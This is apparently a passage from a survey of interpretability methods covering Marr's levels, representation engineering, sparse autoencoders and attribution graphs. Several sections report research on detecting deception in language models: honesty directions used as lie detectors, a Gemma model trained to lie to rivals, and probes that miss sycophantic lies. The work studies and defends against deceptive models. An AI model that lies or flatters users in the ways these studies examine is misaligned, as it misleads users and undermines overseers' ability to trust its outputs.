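Vilas and colleagues' framework combines Marr's levels, levels of physical organization, and levels of abstraction, which they regard as orthogonal to the other two. They describe neurons, circuits, modules and trajectories of activity as different levels of abstraction within Marr's implementation level. The surveys therefore agree on which of Marr's levels single neurons belong to, but not on where to place almost all larger units.

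| What researchers study | He and colleagues | Keller and Eisenmann | Ku and colleagues | Vilas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Implementational | Implementational | Implementational | Implementational |
| Circuits | Implementational | Algorithmic | Implementational | Implementational |
| Features spread over many neurons | Algorithmic | Algorithmic | Implementational | Implementational |
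| Population geometry | Algorithmic | Not placed | Implementational | Implementational |

Vilas and colleagues illustrate their framework with factual recall. At the computational level, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), and the model has to supply the attribute when given the other two. The reason for this task might be that people use the model as a chatbot and expect true answers.

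At the algorithmic level, one candidate procedure adds points to words associated with the subject, with the relation and with the pair, then picks the word with the highest total. Suppose "France" adds 2 points each to "Paris", "Lyon" and "wine", "capital" adds 2 each to "Paris", "Rome" and "Tokyo", and the pair adds 1 to "Paris". "Paris" wins with 5 points, and the other words have 2 each. With the subject alone, "Paris", "Lyon" and "wine" would tie.

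Vilas and colleagues then add a level from Marr and Tomaso Poggio's 1976 version of the scheme, for the basic operations that make up the algorithm. They propose the key-value pair as such an operation, which could raise the scores. At the implementational level, either MLP or attention sublayers could provide these pairs. Replacing one type of sublayer with the other would change the parts but not the scoring procedure, and dividing an MLP sublayer into its neurons would describe the same implementation in more detail.

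Vilas and colleagues also use the framework to explain why, in work on editing facts in GPT models, the place where patching located a fact was not reliably a good place to change it. They suggest that the researchers had identified parts of the model without working out the steps those parts perform.

Vilas and colleagues say that the implementational level is easy to recognize because its descriptions use the terms in which engineers design a model, such as MLP layers and attention heads. This criterion makes the boundary with the algorithmic level harder to apply. They also treat directions as part of the implementation, but a direction found after training is not one of those terms. And "this head copies the name and that head suppresses the repeated one" uses the engineers' terms but describes a procedure. A list of a circuit's parts is therefore an implementational description, while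 an account of the operations they perform in order is an algorithmic one. Vilas and colleagues accept this in practice, since they credit several circuit studies with giving both kinds of description.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide methods mainly by the question researchers are trying to answer. "Semantic interpretation" studies what a network represents, and "algorithmic interpretation" studies what operations it performs. Within each category, researchers can choose units of different sizes. They can look for representations in neurons, directions or more complicated nonlinear patterns, and they can look for operations starting from neurons or attention heads. Both categories belong to Marr's middle level, so even a study of a single neuron can belong to that level.

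### What counts as implementation in a network

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "implementation". Marr meant whatever carries out the algorithm, and in a neural network that could be the chips, the software, or the weights and neurons that the software simulates, among other things. Keller and Eisenmann use more than one of these meanings. In introducing Marr's scheme, they identify the physical substrate with computer hardware and the algorithm with the transformer's matrix multiplications. They later put neurons at the implementational level, although a neuron's activation is one of the numbers that those multiplications help to produce.

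Davies and Khakzar define implementation as realization in a "physical or software medium", which is broad enough to include all the candidates. They also explain why calling the matrix multiplications the algorithm is not very informative. Without interpreting the numbers, a researcher can say only that the representations are the activation vectors and the algorithm is the forward pass, the full calculation from input to output. Every transformer with the same design would get the same description, whether or not it had learned that Dallas is in Texas.

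Ku and colleagues define the implementational level by the network's weights and units, and Vilas and colleagues speak of a "virtual substrate". Leaving out the hardware is reasonable for most purposes. The same weights give almost the same answers on different chips, so the choice of chip seldom explains what a model does.

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) shows that the choice also depends on which system is under study. In one example, a program learns to play Atari games by maximizing its score. Its learning procedure is the algorithm, and the design of its neural network is part of the implementation. In an analysis of only the visual part of that network, the network's design is at the algorithmic level, and the implementation is how processors carry out its calculations.

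Calling neurons "the implementation" is incomplete without saying which algorithm they implement. Weights and neurons implement the procedure that infers Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, while chips implement the multiplications that produce the neurons' activations. A neuron can therefore help carry out one algorithm while another algorithm calculates its activation, much as an action potential can be either a signal or the result of a computation.

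He et al. suspect that the line between algorithm and implementation is weaker in artificial networks than in brains, and Ku et al. agree that networks blur it. A biological neuron's chemistry can vary a good deal without changing the signal it sends, but an artificial neuron has only its arithmetic, so a complete description of it already describes an operation. For the France neuron, the implementational account is the formula with its weights filled in, and the algorithmic account is that the neuron raises the score of Paris when the text mentions France. Both describe the same arithmetic, but the algorithmic account adds what the numbers stand for, which a researcher can only find out by studying how the neuron responds to many inputs and how its output affects later parts of the network.

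### How much a rough sorting can do

Keller and Eisenmann say that their categories fit Marr's levels only roughly. Hamrick and Mohamed expect readers to disagree with what they place at each level, and call this "a desired outcome" because the disagreement exposes hidden assumptions.

He and colleagues give an example in which careful people could draw the boundary between task and algorithm in different places. Some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, so an elephant's skin on the outline of a cat can mislead them. One could say that such a network's task is to recognize objects and that its algorithm looks for textures. One could also say that its task is to recognize objects by texture and that its algorithm is how it compares textures. He and colleagues think either description may be justified. The network and its parts stay the same size under both, so this uncertainty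 gives no reason to sort methods by size.

A better defence of He and colleagues' sorting is that a network may store the variables of its algorithm in populations of neurons. If most neurons respond to several unrelated things, one neuron's activity will not reveal whether the model is currently representing Texas. The researcher has to read the variable from a pattern across many neurons, so any description of the algorithm's steps will mention patterns. In that case, methods for studying populations will tend to produce algorithmic accounts because of how networks happen to work, and the sorting will usually be right.

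Another advantage of population geometry is that it does not depend on which neuron does what. Suppose two neurons respond to a cat with activations (1, 0) and to a dog with (0, 1). Another network might have the same pair of patterns rotated by 45 degrees, giving roughly (0.71, 0.71) for the cat and (−0.71, 0.71) for the dog. The first neuron responds only to the cat in the original network, but its counterpart responds to both animals, in opposite directions. The distance between the two patterns is √2 in both networks, and a later layer with suitable weights could separate them equally well. The same geometry can occur in different arrangements of neurons, as the same algorithm can run on different hardware, which is a good reason to associate population geometry with the algorithmic level.

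Geometry describes only how the network arranges its representations, and an algorithm also needs operations on them. He and colleagues acknowledge that geometric measurements cannot show what causes the network's behaviour, and recommend using them to suggest and test hypotheses about the algorithm. Variables also don't have to be spread across many neurons. Hu and colleagues cite work on image networks in which single units had recognizable meanings and changing them altered the network's behaviour. Researchers have to find out in each case whether a network keeps a variable in one neuron or in thousands, and either way they still have to show what the network does with it.

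## Representation engineering and the move from neurons to populations

Representation engineering is based on the view that a network represents many of its variables as patterns of activity across large groups of neurons, and that researchers can study those patterns without first working out what each neuron does. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) proposed it as a "top-down" alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which the paper describes as working upwards from neurons and circuits. Studying populations instead of individual neurons makes the analysis coarser. One diagram in the paper separates this change in granularity from a change in the kind of question researchers ask, but much of the surrounding text does not clearly distinguish the two.

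### Finding a direction for honesty

The method's main example is honesty. Zou and colleagues put each true statement in a set into two prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest. They record the activation vector at each token of the statement in both prompts. Subtracting one prompt's vector from the other's at the same token cancels most of what the prompts share, such as the statement's topic, and leaves the difference the instruction makes.

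They then look for a single direction that the differences share, using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The analysis normally subtracts the vectors' average first, which would remove what the differences share, so they reverse the sign of every second difference. Suppose four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1), where the first number comes from the instruction and the second from something incidental. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), would leave only the incidental variation. Reversing every second difference instead gives (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). These average to zero and vary most along the first axis, so the analysis picks out that axis.

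The result is a "reading vector", and a new activation vector's honesty score is how strongly it points in the same direction. The analysis does not determine which end of the direction is the honest one, so the researchers use a few labelled examples to decide. On new examples, the score distinguished the honest instruction from the dishonest one more than 90% of the time. For concepts that describe a text rather than the model's conduct, such as how pleasant a situation is, the researchers ask the model how much of the concept each text contains and compare the activation vectors.

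Researchers can also use the vector to steer the model. If *R* is the activation vector and *v* the reading vector, they can add a multiple of *v* while the model writes, or remove whatever part of *R* lies along *v*:

*R*′ = *R* + α*v*  or  *R*′ = *R* − (*R* · *v* / *v* · *v*) *v*

With *R* = (2, 5) and *v* = (1, 0), adding 3*v* gives (5, 5), and removing the part along *v* gives (0, 5). Subtracting the honesty vector led one model to say that the world's highest mountain is in the United States, and adding it made a model tell the truth despite instructions to lie. The effect was smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 34.1% in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, and from 35.9% to 42.4% in one with 13 billion. Computing a new vector for each question from a pair of contrasting prompts raised the scores to 47.9% and 54.0%.

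### Two views of the brain, each with an algorithm

The paper's diagram compares the two approaches at Marr's algorithmic and implementational levels. For mechanistic interpretability, it lists "node-to-node connections" at the algorithmic level and neurons, pathways and circuits at the implementational level. For representation engineering, it lists "representational spaces" at the algorithmic level and the global activity of populations of neurons at the implementational level. The approaches differ in the size of the unit they study, and each covers both algorithmic and implementational questions. Unlike the surveys that place all circuits at the implementational level, the diagram also includes an algorithmic description of circuits.

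Zou and colleagues took the contrast from the neuroscientists David Barack and John Krakauer, who in 2021 described two views of how brains produce cognition. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, explains cognition much as he explained reflexes, by tracing signals that particular neurons transform and pass along particular connections. The Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield for his work on computation in distributed networks, treats the activity of a whole population of neurons as a point in a high-dimensional space. It explains cognition by how the point moves or how one space maps onto another.

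Suppose a monkey watches a field of dots, some drifting together and the rest moving at random, and moves its eyes to show the direction of the drift. In the Sherringtonian explanation, neurons in one brain area respond to the motion and send signals to neurons in another, which add up the signals until the total crosses a threshold and the monkey chooses. A Hopfieldian would record many neurons at once and plot their joint activity in a space with two axes, one for the strength of the motion and one for the choice, so that the decision appears as a path through that space.

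The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views differ on whether the wiring between specific neurons belongs in the explanation of cognition. Both have room for single neurons and for populations, and Barack and Krakauer reject the idea that the dispute is simply one of size. For a Hopfieldian, different samples of neurons from the same population should reveal the same path, and the wiring only helps to explain why the path exists. An interpretability researcher who studies thousands of neurons at a time, but explains their activity by the weights that connect them, would therefore be a Sherringtonian.

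### Three meanings of "top-down"

The paper's appendix blurs the distinction in a table that associates "top-down" with big chunks, mind and psychology, functional explanations, and breaking a large problem into smaller ones. The appendix also warns against reducing representations to "a lower-level of analysis", meaning neurons. In Marr's terms, neurons are smaller parts, and all three of his questions apply to them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) contains the same confusion in its statement that Marr's levels "codify different levels of granularity".

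The term "top-down" combines three properties that can each occur without the others, and an honesty direction has all three. First, the direction is a large unit, because it draws on a whole activation vector with thousands of entries. Second, honesty is an abstract concept. Third, the researchers started from that concept and looked for the activity that accompanies it.

For size and abstractness, it helps to distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. Williams and colleagues borrow these terms from philosophy. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that carries the information, here the pattern of activity, and the content is what it stands for, here honesty. Examples exist for each combination:

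| Vehicle | Concrete content | Abstract content |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | A vertical edge, in image networks | Whether a review is positive, in a network that predicts text |
| A direction across a whole activation vector | Dogs | Honesty |

Zou and colleagues found a direction for dogs in much the same way as they found one for honesty. Honesty is a more abstract concept than dogs, but both directions have as many entries as the activation vector. Their account of earlier work cites the sentiment neuron.

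Whether researchers start from a concept or from the network's activity is also independent of the size of the units they study. One researcher could start from the concept of honesty and look for a single neuron that tracks it. Another could use a sparse autoencoder to split a population's activity into thousands of directions, and only then ask what each one represents.

Describing a population as a "big chunk" of the network also does not distinguish it well from a circuit. A reading vector describes activity in one layer, while a circuit can run from the first layer to the last. A population is larger than a single neuron, but a circuit may contain many populations.

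The honesty direction is the same kind of explanation as a neuron that tracks honesty. A full algorithmic account of either would also describe what determines its activity and which later steps use it.

### What an honesty direction stands for

The vehicle is a list of numbers and is easy to specify, but its content is harder to establish. The two prompts in each training pair contain the same true statement and differ only in the instruction, so the direction might stand for honesty, for having instructions to be honest, or for the role of an honest speaker. Williams and colleagues note that people can say false things in fiction, jokes and role play without lying, and a model that states a falsehood on request may be doing something similar.

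Zou and colleagues have evidence against the narrowest of these readings. The direction also responded when the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, as when it had to explain a killing to the police. Other results suggest that the direction captures something broader than honesty. Their lie detector, built from this direction, reacted when a model wrote that it might be tempting to "say that I did better", although the model had just said that it would admit its true grade, so the detector may have been responding to the topic of lying. A similar indicator for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text.

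*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a controlled game to show how training data can leave unclear which of two things a probe reads. The prompt gives a model a secret digit, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model is supposed to tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite digit to a rival. The true digit and the required answer are always the same with an ally, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be reading either one. They differ with a rival, where a secret of 1 requires the answer 0.

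Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, until it lied to every rival in the test, and then tested the probe on those conversations. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen example with one label scores higher than a randomly chosen example with the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the secret could still be read from them, though a researcher who assumed that the first probe measured truth might have concluded that the model had stopped representing it.

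The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two meanings. The prompt also states the digit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of it rather than anything like a belief. The ambiguity comes from the training labels, which are the same for allies under either meaning, so adding more allies would not remove it.

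Philosophers disagree about what gives a representation its content. The candidates Williams and colleagues list include its relations to inputs, outputs and other representations. Many philosophers would also require that the system use the information. Steering gives some evidence of use, because changing the activity changes what the model says. But an intervention can change the output for reasons largely unrelated to the supposed content, so the evidence is stronger when a change along the honesty direction affects whether the model lies in many settings and leaves its other behaviour unchanged.

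### What deleting a layer shows

Zou and colleagues argue that circuits probably cannot explain neural networks completely, even in principle. Their main evidence is that researchers can delete whole layers from networks in which each layer adds its output to a running total, such as transformers, with surprisingly little harm to performance. Zou and colleagues take this as support for iterative refinement, in which successive layers improve the same representation, and call the findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

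The running total explains part of the result. Deleting a layer removes what that layer would have added, but the contributions of earlier layers remain, and later layers still run on a somewhat different input. Suppose two attention heads in different layers each add 3 to the score of "Paris", and the best rival scores 2. Deleting either layer leaves "Paris" ahead 3 to 2, while deleting both leaves it behind 0 to 2. The two heads still form a circuit, with a backup. A researcher who deleted one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that neither head mattered.

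A researcher can also describe iterative refinement in terms of components. Suppose the correct value is 16 and each layer moves the current estimate halfway towards it. Starting from 0, four layers give 8, 12, 14 and 15. If any one layer is missing, the estimate ends at 14, so no single layer is essential, even though the researcher can describe what each one does.

Robustness to deletion is evidence against a different procedure, a strict pipeline in which each layer needs the result of the previous one. If a single layer supplied "Texas" and a later one used it to get "Austin", deleting the earlier layer would prevent the model from reaching the answer. The experiment therefore helps distinguish between algorithms, but it gives no reason to prefer populations to neurons, because deleting a layer removes both its neurons and their population activity. A small loss in overall performance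 also does not show that every behaviour survived.

If a model has several routes to an answer, a diagram of one route is incomplete, and a diagram of all of them may be too complicated to use. A description of how the representation changes from layer to layer could be shorter and more useful, though it would leave out how each layer produces the change.

### Complex systems and emergence

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the 2023 paper, and Laura Hiscott extend the case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers. They call the argument from deleted layers strong and conclude that components in isolation reveal much less than "the organization between them". Defenders of circuits can accept that conclusion, because a circuit includes both components and their connections.

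The essay argues more broadly that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections produce properties that smaller collections of the same components lack. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour by calculating what each neuron contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability researchers should likewise begin with large-scale patterns.

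They add that when a model's weights fill terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out nearly everything in the model, including the rare cases in which dangerous behaviour may occur. They also point to a poor record. DeepMind researchers, for example, spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed a single task. They found components that seemed responsible, but these performed less well when the task's format changed slightly.

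The argument from emergence is weaker than the argument from effort. The appendix to *Representation Engineering* defines emergent phenomena as those not found in a system's parts. By that definition, adding 47 and 38 is emergent in Marr's cash register, since no one column of digits does it alone. The columns and the catches between them still explain how the register adds. A property that no part has can therefore have a mechanistic explanation, if the explanation covers how the parts work together.

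Williams and colleagues respond to the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. They argue that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and that the smallest are not the most real or the only ones that count as mechanisms. Meteorologists who explain a storm by warm, moist air rising and cooling are describing a mechanism with very large parts. Researchers could likewise describe a mechanism for honesty whose parts are populations of neurons, if they explained what produces the activity along the honesty direction and how that activity changes the activity in later layers.

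This reply does not answer the complaints about cost and poor results, which have to be settled case by case. But the argument about length also applies to representation engineering. A reading vector reduces thousands of activations to one score, a far more drastic summary than a circuit diagram, so it too can miss the rare cases that matter for safety.

### How reliably directions read and steer

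Truth directions work best on material like their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kinds of statement they were trained on, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the kinds together gave high scores on every dataset. The information was therefore available to a linear probe, but probes trained on narrower data learned directions that did not capture it.

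Zou and colleagues' pairs have the same limitation. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, which includes a probe trained on those pairs and 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four models. The probe missed lies in a dataset built from questions about hazardous subjects, while a probe trained on the benchmark itself caught them. Researchers at Anthropic mention the hypothesis that detectors learn the wrong features when they are trained on lies the model did not produce spontaneously.

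Some reported successes have also turned out to be smaller when rechecked. An earlier probe, trained on pairs of contrasting prompts, reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested Zou and colleagues' method against its rivals in *AxBench*, using a much larger set of concepts. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models, and gave each method 144 training examples per concept. To test reading, they measured how well each method recognized text containing the concept. To test steering, they had another language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it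 was. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Reading (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' method | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

In Wu and colleagues' test, Zou and colleagues' method did worse than taking the difference between two averages, and steering with any of the three directions was far less effective than a written prompt. The test did not suit the method well, because Wu and colleagues paired the training examples at random, whereas Zou and colleagues report better results when the two members of a pair differ only in the concept. Many of the concepts were also about particular words or topics rather than abstract ones like honesty.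 The results therefore do not show how the method would do with carefully matched pairs for an abstract concept.

Reading and steering need separate tests because a direction can indicate a concept accurately even if the model makes little use of it. The linear probe, for example, recognized concepts almost as well as any method but had almost no power to steer. Zou and colleagues had found the same thing on a smaller scale when they compared ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing activity along it barely changed the model's behaviour.

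Other evaluations found steering more effective. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) collected 24 papers that compared representation engineering with prompting and found that representation engineering steered better in 75% of cases. In *RepBench* (2026), which draws its training examples from 337 public datasets, five ways of changing activations produced the intended behaviour on 82–91% of prompts. More varied training data also made it easier to identify concepts from activations. Pooling examples from three benchmarks instead of using one raised the accuracy in matching activations to the right one of 16 concepts from 0.206 to 0.339, compared with about 0.06 for guessing.

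Earlier work had found that steering succeeded on some of 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality and failed on others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering on these sets in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the resulting vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

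Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, which produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions for the same behaviour but worked about equally well. A vector that steers a model towards honesty may therefore be one of several that would do so, and its success does not show that the model uses that direction to represent honesty.

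## Sparse autoencoder features and feature-level circuits

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find directions and interpret them afterwards, rather than starting from a chosen concept such as honesty. Some then trace how these directions influence one another, hoping to explain a procedure and not only list features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to copy the activation vectors of a larger one. Researchers run a language model over a great deal of text and record the activation vector *x* at one place, such as the residual stream at layer 8. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild *x* from a list *f* in which most entries are zero:

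*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

The encoder matrix *E* and the constant *b* turn the vector into the list, and the function σ sets negative entries to zero. Each entry of *f* is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of the decoder matrix *D* is that feature's direction. The copy *x̂* is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant *c*. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

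‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second is a penalty *S*, weighted by λ, that grows as more features become active. In the simplest version, *S* is the sum of the activations. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries of *f*. Without a penalty or limit like these, the autoencoder could copy every vector perfectly by giving each neuron one feature for its positive values and another for its negative values, which would reveal nothing beyond the neurons themselves.

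Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the arrows of the three features that share a two-dimensional space, which are 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is active, *f* is (1, 0, 0) and the autoencoder rebuilds the original vector exactly. If A and B are both active, their readings are 0.5 each, so the autoencoder picks out the right features but rebuilds a vector half as long as the original.

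A whole MLP sublayer or attention head does many different jobs across texts, the same problem that led researchers from neurons to features. In *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used language models to rate how interpretable various units were. Features from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder scored well above neurons, even when the comparison ignored the neurons' weaker activations.

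### The old question in new units

Describing activations in terms of features changes the units of the description but not the question it answers. The same is true of describing a direction that responds to blue instead of a neuron that does. Saying what a feature represents belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, but only to the part that concerns representations.

The other half concerns operations, which a list of features doesn't show. Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its active features represent Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin. The model might infer Texas from Dallas and then use Texas to find Austin. Or it might have memorized a link from Dallas to Austin, while the Texas feature activates only because Dallas and Texas often occur together, and no later step uses it. The list of features would be the same in both cases, so a researcher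 also needs to know how each feature affects the others.

### Larger dictionaries and narrower features

Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder has, and the full set is called its dictionary. A larger dictionary often divides one feature into several, which researchers call feature splitting. In Anthropic's early work, for example, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary. One responded to letters in base64, one to digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

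Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A feature for saying "during" should have been active on all twelve, but no feature was, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases from a general one, so that the general feature might respond to American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

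Feature splitting makes a description finer in an unusual sense, by narrowing each feature's content, or the range of inputs that activate it. The feature's vehicle, its direction, does not get smaller, because it still has as many entries as the activation vector.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the right units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members cannot be divided further. They mainly studied eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 features, one for each entry of the model's activation vector, to 98,304, or 128 per entry.

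To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which was now included twice, so they removed the feature's counterparts when inserting it. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

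Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information as well as describing some things too broadly.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder to rebuild the 49,152 feature directions of one dictionary from 2,304 parts. Each direction used about four parts on average. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

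The sparsity penalty helps to explain why large dictionaries contain such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape, but a blue square then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature per coloured shape, so the penalty favours it. "Blue square" is narrower than "blue", but it combines two simpler features. A larger dictionary can therefore combine the features of a smaller one as well as divide them.

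The evidence against completeness is stronger, because Leask and colleagues measured it on the model's own activations. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation among the directions, so much of what makes the Einstein direction distinctive lies outside its listed parts. The breakdown also describes only how one set of directions relates to another, and doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from science and Germany.

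Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a single correct division, so in their view feature splitting looks like a defect only to someone who expects such a division. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

### Features that change and subspaces that recur

Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, varying only the random initialization. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and kept the 64 most active. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

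About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features responded mostly to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. They were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature. Even so, removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more.

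Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but a subspace of activation space that captured the unstable features of one run also closely fitted those of the others. For example, one run might describe a three-dimensional space with directions along its three axes, while another uses a tilted set that includes (1, 1, 1). That direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each axis, too low to count as a match, but both sets span the same space.

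Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, while the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Crowding is therefore enough to produce instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

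The share of unstable features also depends on the autoencoder's design and training time. With the older design, which penalizes the sum of activations, fewer than 1% of features were unstable at a similar sparsity, but the copies explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design. Training the main design for longer reduced its unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

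As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features almost disappeared, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. A feature with a sensible description may therefore not be reproducible or reflect anything the network learned.

These results are a good reason to prefer a subspace to a single feature when only the subspace recurs, but they do not provide a procedure.

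### Tracing the capital of the state containing Dallas

Researchers use attribution graphs to describe the steps a model takes to reach a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied Ameisen and colleagues' method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

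They first built a replacement model, in which interpretable features stand in for the neurons of the MLP sublayers. The features come from a transcoder. Instead of copying an activation vector, a transcoder takes what an MLP sublayer receives and predicts what it will put out. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the prediction for that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer *n* is

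*ŷ*ₙ = *D*₁ₙ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₙ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₙₙ*a*ₙ,

where *a*ₖ lists the feature activations at layer *k* and *D*ₖₙ converts them into a contribution to layer *n*. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Running a model entirely on such predictions is a severe test, because errors build up from layer to layer. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with great confidence.

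Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an "error node", which nobody can interpret, and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The outputs match the original model's exactly, but only because of the error nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that these corrections are specific to one input, so the match doesn't carry over to others.

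Fixing the attention patterns makes it easy to calculate how much one feature influences another. The influence is the first feature's activation multiplied by a connection weight, and a feature becomes active when the sum of its incoming influences exceeds its threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 4. A Texas feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3, features for capitals contribute 2, and an error node contributes −0.5. The total is 4.5, so the feature is active. Without the Texas feature, the total would be 1.5 and the "Austin" feature would be inactive.

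A full graph of these influences can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it to the nodes with the most influence on the answer. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. On a prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and the default pruning left 55.

The researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into "supernodes", groups with related meanings and similar roles in the graph. For this prompt, they group all of Haiku's Texas features together, including one that responds to the state's law and government. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

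The simplified diagram has one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital". Both lead to "say Austin" and from there to the answer. The underlying graph also connects Dallas features directly to Austin features, bypassing Texas.

### Where the grain is chosen and where the algorithm is claimed

The finished diagram combines several kinds of decision:

| Step | What the researchers decide | What kind of decision it is |
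|---|---|---|
| Training the transcoder | How many features to use and how strongly to penalize activity | Grain |
| Pruning | How weak an influence to ignore | How much to leave out |
| Grouping into supernodes | Which features to treat as one | Grain |
| Labelling | What the features in a group stand for | Representation |
| Drawing the arrows | Which groups raise or lower the activity of which others | Procedure, in the replacement model |
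| Intervening on Haiku | Whether Haiku responds as the arrows predict | Test of the procedure, in Haiku |

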